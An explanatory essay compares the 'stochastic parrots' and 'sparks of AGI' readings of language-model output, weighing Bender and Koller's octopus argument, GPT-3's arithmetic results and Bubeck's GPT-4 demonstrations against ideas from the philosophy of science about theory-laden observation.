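# "Stochastic Parrots" and "Sparks of AGI" as Rival Readings of What Language Models Write

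## Two readings of the same kind of text

"Stochastic parrots" and "sparks of AGI" are shorthand for two opposing views of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs are trained to predict text and can write fluent prose on almost any subject. One view holds that this prose recombines word patterns and that human readers supply whatever meaning it seems to have. The other holds that some of it is early evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means a system that performs at about human level across many domains. The phrases come from the titles of two papers, published in 2021 and 2023. The models in those papers are long out of date, but the argument continues. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, still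 describe an "impasse" between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching".

### Four papers, 2020 to 2023

The sceptical view began as an argument from linguistics. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language (marks on a page, characters in a file) cannot in principle learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent it can evoke, roughly what a speaker wants to achieve by using that form. They made the case with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps into a telegraph cable. They had Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 in mind.

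Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, accepted that conclusion and considered its consequences for society. They argued that people mistake the output of ever larger models for meaningful speech, and that this mistake, combined with biased training data, leads to harm. By then these models included GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and Google's Switch-C, with about 1.6 trillion. "Stochastic parrot" is their name for a model that joins words by probability without reference to meaning.

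Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, surveyed the debate in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They set out the arguments on each side and concluded that the existing methods of cognitive science cannot settle them. The survey does not cover GPT-4, because they posted the first version in October 2022 and the final revision in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. They aimed to report other people's views, though they have leanings of their own. In the institute's announcement, Mitchell said that the models "have the appearance of understanding but do not have experiences", and Krakauer compared them to a mechanical library.

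In the same week of March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 is "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted those words the next day in order to attack them. OpenAI had given the researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. The researchers supported their claim with a long series of demonstrations, including a unicorn that GPT-4 drew by writing code.

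| Paper | Date | Models discussed | Model-written text on show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | July 2020 | BERT, GPT-2 | A dozen GPT-2 completions |
| Bender and colleagues | March 2021 | BERT and its variants, GPT-2, GPT-3, Switch-C and others | One GPT-3 passage, borrowed from another study |
| Mitchell and Krakauer | October 2022 (posted), March 2023 (published) | BERT, GPT-3, ChatGPT, LaMDA, PaLM | None; they discuss other people's results |
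| Bubeck and colleagues | March 2023 | Pre-release GPT-4 | Large parts of a 154-page paper |

The two groups of experts behind these slogans looked at outputs from models of very different ability, although the slogans suggest that they disagreed about the same outputs. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", four of its five continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. Bubeck and colleagues worked with a model two generations later. A sceptic in 2020 and an enthusiast in 2023 could therefore have seemed to contradict each other even if both described their material fairly.

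The two readings can be compared on the same text only where one side comments on the other's examples, which has happened less often than one might expect. Bender discussed *Sparks* on a podcast two weeks after it appeared. According to the transcript, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), she had not read the whole paper, and said she was "surely not going to waste my time reading" the GPT-4 output in it. She objected to the method. Marcus, too, attacked the claim more than the examples, asking whether a calculator or Siri might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. Bender and Bubeck debated face to face in March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), they argued mainly about understanding in general, benchmarks and the uses of chatbots.

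### How a language model is trained

Both sides accept the same basic description of how language models work. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained on string prediction, which means estimating the likelihood of each possible token (a character, word or piece of text) given some context. For the training sentence "The glass fell and broke", the model receives "The glass fell and" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "broke" gets 2%, the training procedure computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, and adjusts the parameters so that "broke" would get a slightly higher probability next time. This repeats token by token through the corpus, which for GPT-3 was 570 gigabytes of text. BERT's training differs in that the hidden word can be in the middle of a sentence, with context on both sides.

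At each step, the model therefore produces a list of probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token from the list, adds it to the context, runs the model again, and repeats. The word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" refers to the randomness in how the program picks tokens.

Older models worked on the same principle with much less context. An n-gram model predicts each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer, so its text soon drifts off topic. Transformers, the network design behind BERT and the GPT series, take in far longer stretches and can keep to a topic for paragraphs. That change made the dispute possible, since nobody thought n-gram models had general intelligence.

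Both sides sometimes imply that this description settles more than it does. It specifies what the training rewards, but not what a network with billions of parameters computes in order to predict well, and Mitchell and Krakauer note that even the people who build these networks have limited intuitions about that. Developers also now put a model through further stages of training after text prediction, some of them designed to fit its answers to what users want. Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, reports the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora's view that the parrot label should have died with GPT-4, partly for this reason. The article also describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that made repeated attempts at each problem and was then trained on the answers an automatic grader marked correct. Bender and Koller's definition covers only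 systems trained solely on string prediction, so it is unclear whether their argument applies to such a system at all.

### Theory-laden observation

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is "a 'theory-laden' undertaking", because prior knowledge of a thing shapes how we observe it. Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962, adding that what people see also depends on what their earlier experience "has taught" them to see. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sentences, calls Hanson's version weak and rather vague. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, last revised in January 2026) suggest that a theory can influence three separate things: what observers see, what they infer from it, and which tests they think are worth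 running.

Arthur Worthington's study of milk drops is an example of theory shaping observation itself. From 1875 he studied splashes by the light of a brief flash and drew them as symmetrical stars. When he switched to photography in 1894, he found irregular splats. In his old drawings, he discovered that he had recorded some lopsided splashes and dismissed them as accidents.

Readers of machine-written text face a similar hazard called the Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit a machine that uses language with understanding on what Mitchell and Krakauer call "even the faintest hint" of humanlike behaviour. It is named after ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what a person typed and returning stock phrases or the person's own words turned into a question. People formed attachments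 to it even when they knew what it was. Bender and colleagues attribute the effect to the way people interpret any text in their own language as they would another person's, guessing at the writer's beliefs and intentions even when there is no writer. For them coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". ELIZA shows that a very simple program can give an impression of understanding. It cannot show that the impression is false in a given case, since people get the same impression from one another.

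Two observers can also agree completely on what they see but interpret it differently. The chemist Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test gases by mixing a sample with nitric oxide over water and noting the change in water level. Both men reported the same levels. Priestley thought they measured phlogiston, a substance he believed burning gave off, while Lavoisier came to think they measured oxygen.

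Bender and Koller discuss a possible case of this in their own field: translation systems trained on separate bodies of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. If such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion that form alone cannot teach meaning. They conclude instead that accurate translation may not require understanding. Someone more open to machine understanding would take the same accuracy as a sign that the system had picked up some meaning, and the translations alone would not show which reading was right.

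How people see something also affects how they choose to test it. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle collecting different data from the same pendulum. The Aristotelian, who sees a stone struggling to fall, would measure its weight, how high someone had raised it and how long it took to come to rest. Galileo would measure the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

In much of the quarrel over language models, the two sides read the same kind of text differently. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that researchers gave benchmarks names, such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", that reflect an assumption that doing well takes humanlike understanding. Bender objected that the tests in *Sparks* lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown they measure intelligence in a language model. She argued that we may learn something from a bar exam about a human candidate,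 who has to remember the law, but nothing of interest about an LLM. Bubeck also distrusts benchmarks but draws the opposite conclusion. At the 2025 debate, the Computer History Museum reports, he said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and that one can judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep its understanding goes. Four years earlier, Bender and her co-authors had used nearly the same words to warn against trusting that kind of judgement.

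The dispute is still more than a matter of taste. Using a thermometer depends on theory about thermometers, but people can still measure temperature with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how physicists dealt with a conflict between the laboratories of Hans Pettersson and Ernest Rutherford. Pettersson's assistants, watching a screen for faint flashes from particle strikes, saw them with certain elements where Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited, had the assistants watch as usual, and secretly switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Both laboratories accepted the result, and neither had to give up its theory first. The check worked because it included a condition in which the particle strikes the assistants were looking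 for could not happen.

### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation separates the ways in which prior belief can carry a reading. The numbers are invented. Three people read the same impressive answer from a model and ask whether the model understands what it wrote. The rule for updating is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this answer if the model understands, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model does not.

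- Anna starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks the answer 20 times likelier from a model that understands. Her odds become 20 to 9, and her probability 20/29, or about 69%.
- Omar also starts at 10%, but thinks a model without understanding would produce the answer just as easily. His ratio is 1 and he stays at 10%.
- Ruth holds that understanding is impossible in principle for such a system. She starts at zero, and zero times any ratio is zero.

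Anna and Omar have the same prior but disagree about the test, which experiments can help resolve. If someone shows that a crude program gives equally good answers, Anna should lower her ratio from 20 towards 1. If every cruder method fails, Omar should raise his. A second answer with its own ratio of 20 would raise Anna's confidence to about 98%, but only if it is independent evidence. When both answers could come from the same accidental cue in the training data, the second adds very little.

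No output will change Ruth's mind unless someone also undermines the argument that put her at zero or shows that it doesn't apply to the model. Bender and Koller take nearly the same position on systems trained purely on form, though they allow that a system could conceivably learn some meaning from data that connect words to something else, such as photographs.

The calculation also depends on all three meaning the same thing by "understands". Krakauer doubted that researchers do. In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023), he answered "yes and no" and added that it is not clear people agree on the concept when they say a model does or doesn't understand them. If Anna means reliable performance on a wide range of tasks and Ruth means a grasp of what a speaker intends, then 69% and zero are answers to different questions, and both could be reasonable.

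## Arguments from theory that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller offer an argument for ruling out machine understanding before reading any output. They define meaning as a relation M between E, the expressions of a language, and I, the communicative intents of the people who use it. M is a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i, and understanding an expression means getting from e back to i. The intents always concern something outside language, though it need not be physical and can include bank accounts or hypothetical worlds in a speaker's mind.

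A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same wherever people use the expression. Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here." The conventional meaning is that the temperature is low, and the intent might be to get the host to close a window. The host can understand the conventional meaning by knowing English, but to infer the intent, the host must also know about the window and guess what the guest wants. Conventional meanings need interpretations too, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Both relations therefore connect expressions to something outside language.

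Training text contains only the expressions, not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it gives too little signal to learn either M or C, and that more text would not help. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that someone who knows no Chinese could not learn what Chinese words mean from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "the intents are not in the data" to "a model cannot learn them". This doesn't hold as a general rule about learning, because statisticians often infer things they never observed from their effects on the data, and Bender and Koller themselves describe text as a projection of people's intents. They also need to claim that text preserves too little about those intents for a model to recover them, and they use their thought experiments to make that claim plausible.

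### The octopus and the Java test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Bender and Koller test O in three conversations. Small talk goes well, because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and need only be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B wrote in similar exchanges: "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she makes sense of it herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from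 them. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

The octopus story resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Searle grants that the answers are perfect but denies that anything in the room understands them. Bender and Koller make a riskier claim, that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". A model's behaviour can therefore count as evidence against this claim, but because they do not specify the test, a defender can respond to any success by calling for a more sensitive one. Julian Michael makes this point in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay published the same month as the paper, and adds that the octopus was meant as an illustration. Bender had told conference participants that she wanted to show what is missing from O's input, whether or not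 O could fool A.

Two narrower thought experiments leave out the creative problem-solving that the bear example requires. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but on no examples of programs running. The testers then ask it for a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and must count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, and they argue that the tests are unfair because the training data lack the information needed to pass them.

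Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from a screen. This evidence fits their argument imperfectly, because television supplies pictures along with speech. If the findings carried over to machines, they would suggest that adding images to text is not enough either, but Bender and Koller allow that it might be.

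### What GPT-2 wrote, and what GPT-3 could add

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear emergency in December 2019. They prompted it with the start of a story in which Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and a survivalist begins to reply. Of the characters they tried, these two gave the best results. They printed the first five completions without picking among them. One advised Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another told him to put the sticks over his head, which would stop his heart, and a third included "#YouCanDoIt". GPT-2 had evidently learned which words appear near bears and sticks. Bender and Koller thought the advice was useless because the model had not learned what the prompt or its own sentences meant.

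Five completions of one prompt cannot establish that cause. Michael suggested another cause, that the test was "out-of-task". GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with Robinson and a survivalist may well be a joke. Likely text is also not always true, since people may write about pigs flying more often than about pigs walking. When the blogger Gwern Branwen tried some of the prompts on GPT-3, he got correct sums and, after some coaxing, reasonable advice about bears. Michael did not think this settled much, because the model could have been reproducing official wildlife advice, and a helpful partner should not need so much coaxing.

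The second appendix contains a firmer prediction. After GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" in five attempts, Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". The prediction was out of date by the time they presented the paper in July 2020. Two months earlier, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* how GPT-3 scored on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each of several types, with and without a few solved examples in the prompt. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces both sets of scores.

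| Addition problems | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit | 34.2% | about 80% |
| Four-digit | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit | 0.65% | 9.3% |

Memorised sums explain very little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is a calculation error. Size mattered a great deal. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit problems right. Much smaller models can now do simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions or trained specifically in arithmetic.

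The prediction was wrong, and these results also weaken Bender and Koller's reply to people who think a model could learn meaning from enough text. They argue that people always have new things to talk about, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But GPT-3 answered sums that it had probably never seen, so a text predictor can produce correct answers without having memorised them. It may not have learned the textbook method, though. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that the small model Gemma-2-2b adds without having learned one general rule, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy is higher for numbers that occur more often in text.

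The thesis about meaning survives the model's success at addition, but defending it requires concessions. A defender can say that addition needs less meaning than expected, since a child can carry digits correctly without thinking about quantities. But Bender and Koller chose arithmetic because they thought it required interpreting language "into an external world", and it is awkward to withdraw that claim after the model succeeds. A defender could also say that the web is full of solved sums, each linking a question to its result. But then ordinary text already contains some grounding, as do recipes with reviews and chess games with their final scores. The argument would still hold for pure form, but very little of what models read would qualify.

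### Which models the argument covers

Bender and Koller exempt some kinds of training data from their argument. They accept that if photographs or other data accompany the text, a system could learn meaning to the extent that those data represent communicative intent. The same applies to datasets in which people have labelled how sentences relate, for instance that one follows from another. The Java code on GitHub also includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

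Michael doubts that the developer has to do anything. Java unit tests often use a line beginning "assertEquals" that lists a function call and then the expected result. To predict the result from the call, a model has to work out what the function returns, so the task arises in the ordinary course of predicting text. Michael cautions that programmers choose what to test in systematic ways, and a model might confuse their habits with the rules of Java.

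Most leading models of 2025 and 2026 fall under at least one exemption. Developers join language models to visual encoders, networks that turn images into a form the language model can use, as *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) describes. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rated outputs more likely. The ratings may reflect human preferences or, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains, come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right, as in AlphaProof's training. The 2020 argument still applies to a text-only model, but only until it goes through these stages.

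A narrower question is how much of the meaning relation M such training can teach. A photograph connects the word "dog" to dogs but reveals little about why someone brings up a dog. A maths checker shows whether an answer is correct. Human ratings come closer to intent, because the rater judges whether a reply gave the person what they asked for. Bender and Koller mention dialogues annotated for success as a promising source of grounding, and preference ratings look much like that. Their paper therefore gives no reason to deny that a current chatbot has learned part of M, though it doesn't show that one has. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) found that models trained on images and rewards can still "collapse to fluent but ungrounded responses" if nothing checks the grounding itself.

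*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the older position that the training of LLMs does not provide the grounded, social relation to meaning that people have. That position now needs a separate argument for models trained on images and human ratings, because the octopus in the thought experiment had neither.

### The passage behind the parrot

In 2021 Bender and colleagues took the conclusion about form and meaning as given and asked why language models' output still reads so well. Their example came from McGuffie and Newhouse, who were studying how extremists might use GPT-3. In a series of questions and answers, the generated text names the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, places it in Syria and gives a long biography of its leader, Dmitry Utkin, with dates, military commands and a seat in parliament. McGuffie and Newhouse needed no more than two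 attempts at any prompt. Bender and colleagues chose the passage because it stays on topic, whether or not the biography is accurate.

Bender and colleagues argue that the coherence of a language model's text comes from the reader, who imagines a writer behind the words, much as ELIZA's users did. In a real conversation, two people share common ground and know that they share it. If nobody meant anything by the text, they argue, the reader's sense of having grasped an implied meaning is an illusion. On this basis they call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning.

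"Stochastic Parrots" goes further than the 2020 paper, which accepted that BERT "has probably learned something about meaning". Bender and colleagues deny that a model's text is grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's mind. They argue that it can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a fair reason to doubt the intent, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out a model of the world, because a network might develop one if doing so improves its text prediction. Finding out whether it has requires examining the network's internals. "Haphazardly stitching" is also a poor description of GPT-3's addition, since its three-digit answers were mostly correct and mostly absent from the training data.

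*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) objects to the parrot comparison on other grounds. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps and then use them, so they gain information from their own text, which parrots don't do. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it leaves open whether the steps mean anything to the model.

Most of "Stochastic Parrots" is about other problems: the money and energy that training takes, web datasets too large to document properly, and the biases that models absorb from this data and pass on. These criticisms do not depend on the theory of meaning, so someone who thinks GPT-4 understands English could accept them all.

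### Could relations between words be enough?

Conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, challenges the definition most directly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the postage stamp as an example. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We could recognise a stamp nobody had thought of before because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. Text is full of such relations, and a model that has learned them would have part of the meaning of "stamp", even if it could not pick one out on a table.

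Text can reveal these relations, they argue, because human thought produced it, just as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon that gravity produces. They also point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often predicts the correct arrangement of a protein around the place where one belongs.

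Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller, in their octopus argument, assume without showing that reference is the key to meaning. The objection is only partly fair. Bender and Koller do call their definition of meaning a working one, but it rests on intents, which can concern abstract or imaginary things, so words like "justice" that refer to no object are not counterexamples. Much of this disagreement is over what to call "meaning". A model could encode every relation between stamps and letters and still miss that someone who asks "Do you have a stamp?" wants one. Piantadosi and Hill have a weaker answer on intent. They think large models probably plan what they write in some implicit way, but concede that this planning is cruder than a person's.

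Michael tries to measure how much the octopus, O, is missing. Suppose O has learned from messages alone where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but not what those six words mean. It swims ashore and A shows it an example of each. O can then immediately use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael's answer is that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender had conceded something similar during the conference, saying that a small "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle get a learner "a long ways". The dispute is then about how large the toehold has to be, which is a more useful question than whether text teaches meaning at all.

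Some evidence suggests that the toehold can be small. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their internal structure with the real one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work on separately trained text and image networks and finds that a simple linear transformation can closely align their internal representations. This result is close to the thought experiment with the unconnected photographs and makes the test look less ridiculous than it did in 2020. However, researchers usually need some matched texts and images to find the transformation, and those pairs are also a toehold.

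Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to an astronomer. Early astronomers could not touch the planets or experiment on them, and at first had no idea why the planets moved. They made progress by preferring simple theories that fit the observations. O could do the same, perhaps starting by noticing that certain words follow the tides. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic because they overlooked how much such built-in preferences can help a learner. He recognises that the tide example is slightly unfair, because O can feel the tides and a language model cannot. However, the simplest theory of the messages might get every relation right and still not reveal which things in the world the messages are about.

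Another reply is that models may not have to make that connection themselves. People who have never observed the Andromeda galaxy can still refer to it, because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that LLMs, trained on what such communities write, may inherit reference in a similar way. If so, the octopus might refer to coconuts even if it couldn't recognise one. That would link it to the world, but it still wouldn't understand what A wants, so the reply answers only half of the 2020 argument.

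### Is "stochastic parrot" a hypothesis?

In May 2026 Bender said that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis that anyone could disprove. According to *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, AInauten's summary of her IEEE Spectrum interview that June, she said that the phrase was never a label for all AI, only for language models that produce synthetic text, and that she had not meant it as an insult.

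She is right that nobody can refute a name, but "stochastic parrot" is also a description, and a description can be false. This one includes claims about how models produce text and what that text lacks. The earlier theory behind the phrase is a hypothesis, whatever one calls the phrase itself, because it led to predictions. Bender and Koller said that pure language models could not do simple arithmetic, which was wrong, and that O's language would eventually diverge from that of someone who grasps what people intend, which is still open. They also named a result that would seem to contradict them, accurate translation learned without paired sentences.

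Critics sometimes test a claim other than the 2020 thesis. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defines a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", that word co-occurrence and other surface patterns can explain everything a model does, and argues against it using tasks in made-up languages. A model's success on these tasks would count against the description "haphazardly stitching", but it would not show that the model grasps anyone's communicative intent, so Bender could accept the result and keep the thesis.

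A remark Bender made in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College is harder to defend. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her as saying that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She said one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this conflicts with GPT-3's results on addition. It correctly answered all 2,000 problems that asked for the sum of two random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The most common sum is 99, which comes up 1% of the time, so someone who always answered 99 would get about 20 right. Bender may have meant that training rewards likely text and that truth is a by-product. That was a fair description of GPT-3, but it no longer fits models whose developers also reward them for correct answers.

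## Demonstrations read as general intelligence

Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had no theory that ruled machine understanding in or out, but some of them expected GPT-4 only to seem to understand. One of them, the mathematician Ronen Eldan, explained why in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life, with a story about his wife, a psychologist. When a mathematics professor they ran into described his research, she answered with a phrase she had picked up from Eldan, "the Johnson graph". It happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought language models used the same trick and that a long enough conversation would expose it. He changed his mind after discussing mathematics with GPT-4 for days.

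*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* presents one output after another, until real ability seems more believable to readers than the mere appearance of it. Whether the outputs should persuade them depends on what else could have produced those outputs.

### New tasks in place of benchmarks

Microsoft staff saw a private demonstration of GPT-4 in September 2022. Those who then got access signed non-disclosure agreements, and a small group met every Friday to compare findings. Their version handled only text, and OpenAI had not yet tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation.

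In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month of GPT-4's release, Bubeck explained why his team distrusted benchmarks. They did not know what OpenAI had put in the training data, so GPT-4 might already have seen the questions. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench test suite to expose this problem, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Most benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4. Exams written for people also don't test abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 outscored every human user on one website's mock interview for an Amazon programming job, yet it remembered nothing from one session to the next. Bender made nearly the same point about the bar exam a few weeks later.

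The researchers therefore made up tasks they thought had never appeared online, and judged the answers by reading them. The new tasks address one rival explanation, that GPT-4 had memorised the whole answer. But the method lacks most of what makes a benchmark useful: questions fixed before anyone sees the answers, a scoring rule, and a success rate. Without a success rate, readers can't tell whether a good answer is typical or lucky. Ece Kamar, a member of the group, admitted that GPT-4's behaviours were "not always consistent" in a New York Times story reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

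### A unicorn in code

Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for putting diagrams into mathematical documents by typing out shapes and coordinates. The code drew an oval body on four rectangular legs, with a mane, an oval head and a small yellow triangle for a horn. Bubeck liked the picture partly because it was crude, which made it look like the bare concept of a unicorn. He concluded that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn".

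Bubeck reasoned that nobody would bother to draw a unicorn in TikZ, so GPT-4 had none to copy and must have worked from knowledge of which parts a unicorn has and where they go. To him, having that knowledge meant having the concept. The first step assumes that the training data held nothing close enough to copy. Bubeck said he was sure of this, but by his own account he did not know what the data contained. GPT-4 could also have adapted code that draws horses or other animals in other graphics languages, since the web has a lot of it and the model can translate between programming languages.

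A follow-up experiment is better evidence than the unicorn picture. The researchers deleted the horn from the code, turned the unicorn to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add the missing horn. GPT-4 put it on the head. This surprised Kamar, who had suspected that the model was reproducing a unicorn it had memorised. A memorised horn would have kept its old coordinates and landed at the wrong end. GPT-4 had to work out from the code which oval was the head. That would be easy if the code labelled the head, though Kamar recalled that the researchers could strip the code down as well.

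The experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that GPT-4 could relate the parts of a drawing to lines of code without seeing the drawing. This counts against the view that text tells a model nothing about what code does. It does not contradict Bender and Koller's Java example, because their imagined model had only code to learn from, while GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of English about code and animals. Bubeck went much further when he told This American Life that he felt he was seeing "another type of intelligence", and one correctly placed horn is not enough evidence for that.

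### A book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail

The group also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, the older system, suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and adding the laptop, then the bottle, then the nail, point up on the bottle cap. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer" and said it was not online.

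He inferred that GPT-4 had some grasp of the objects themselves: a book is flat, an egg breaks, and nothing will rest on the point of a nail. This inference assumes that GPT-4 could not have reached the same plan by a simpler method. The exact list of objects was surely new, but the advice to put wide, flat things at the bottom is old, and piling books on eggshells is a familiar classroom demonstration. GPT-4 may have combined pieces like these, but doing so sensibly still takes some knowledge of how eggs, books and weight relate, which Piantadosi and Hill would count as part of the meaning of the words. People could therefore agree on exactly how GPT-4 produced the plan and disagree about whether it understood.

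ChatGPT's failure helps Bubeck's case because it shows that a system can write fluently about eggs and nails without proposing a sensible stack. In the terms of the earlier probability example, Anna therefore has some reason to keep her likelihood ratio above 1. But this is one question put to two systems that differ in ways OpenAI had not disclosed. Asking for many stacks with different objects would have revealed far more. Neither of Bubeck's accounts mentions anyone building the stack, so he also seems to have judged the plan by reading it. Loose eggs roll, so the stack might not hold, and "right" here means what a sensible person might suggest.

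The group did not agree on what to call this behavior. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, lost sleep over GPT-4's answer to a puzzle about where two people would look for a cat that one of them had moved. He was still unwilling to say that GPT-4 truly understood.

### What the authors claimed, and the limits they found

Bubeck and colleagues thought one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI because of the breadth of its abilities. They wrote that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, and that its performance was strikingly close to a person's. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas,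 learning quickly and learning from experience.

"Sparks of AGI" reports that GPT-4 fell short on several items in that list, including planning. Bubeck's favourite example was asking it to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result changes in a certain way. A person would try a few digits first, but GPT-4 just named one, and when that failed it made more mistakes to justify the choice. It also struggled to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first. Writing out intermediate steps helped with arithmetic. On sums of the form 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, GPT-4 then got every answer right with numbers up to 40 and 90% right with numbers up to 200. It was even weaker at learning from experience, because every session started from nothing and users could not easily teach it new concepts.

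Some of GPT-4's errors in "Sparks of AGI" look like parroting. When the researchers gave it functions that worked in reverse, GPT-4 at first called them as if they were the ordinary versions. It also placed a McDonald's at gate C2 of Seattle's airport, when the restaurant was at B3.

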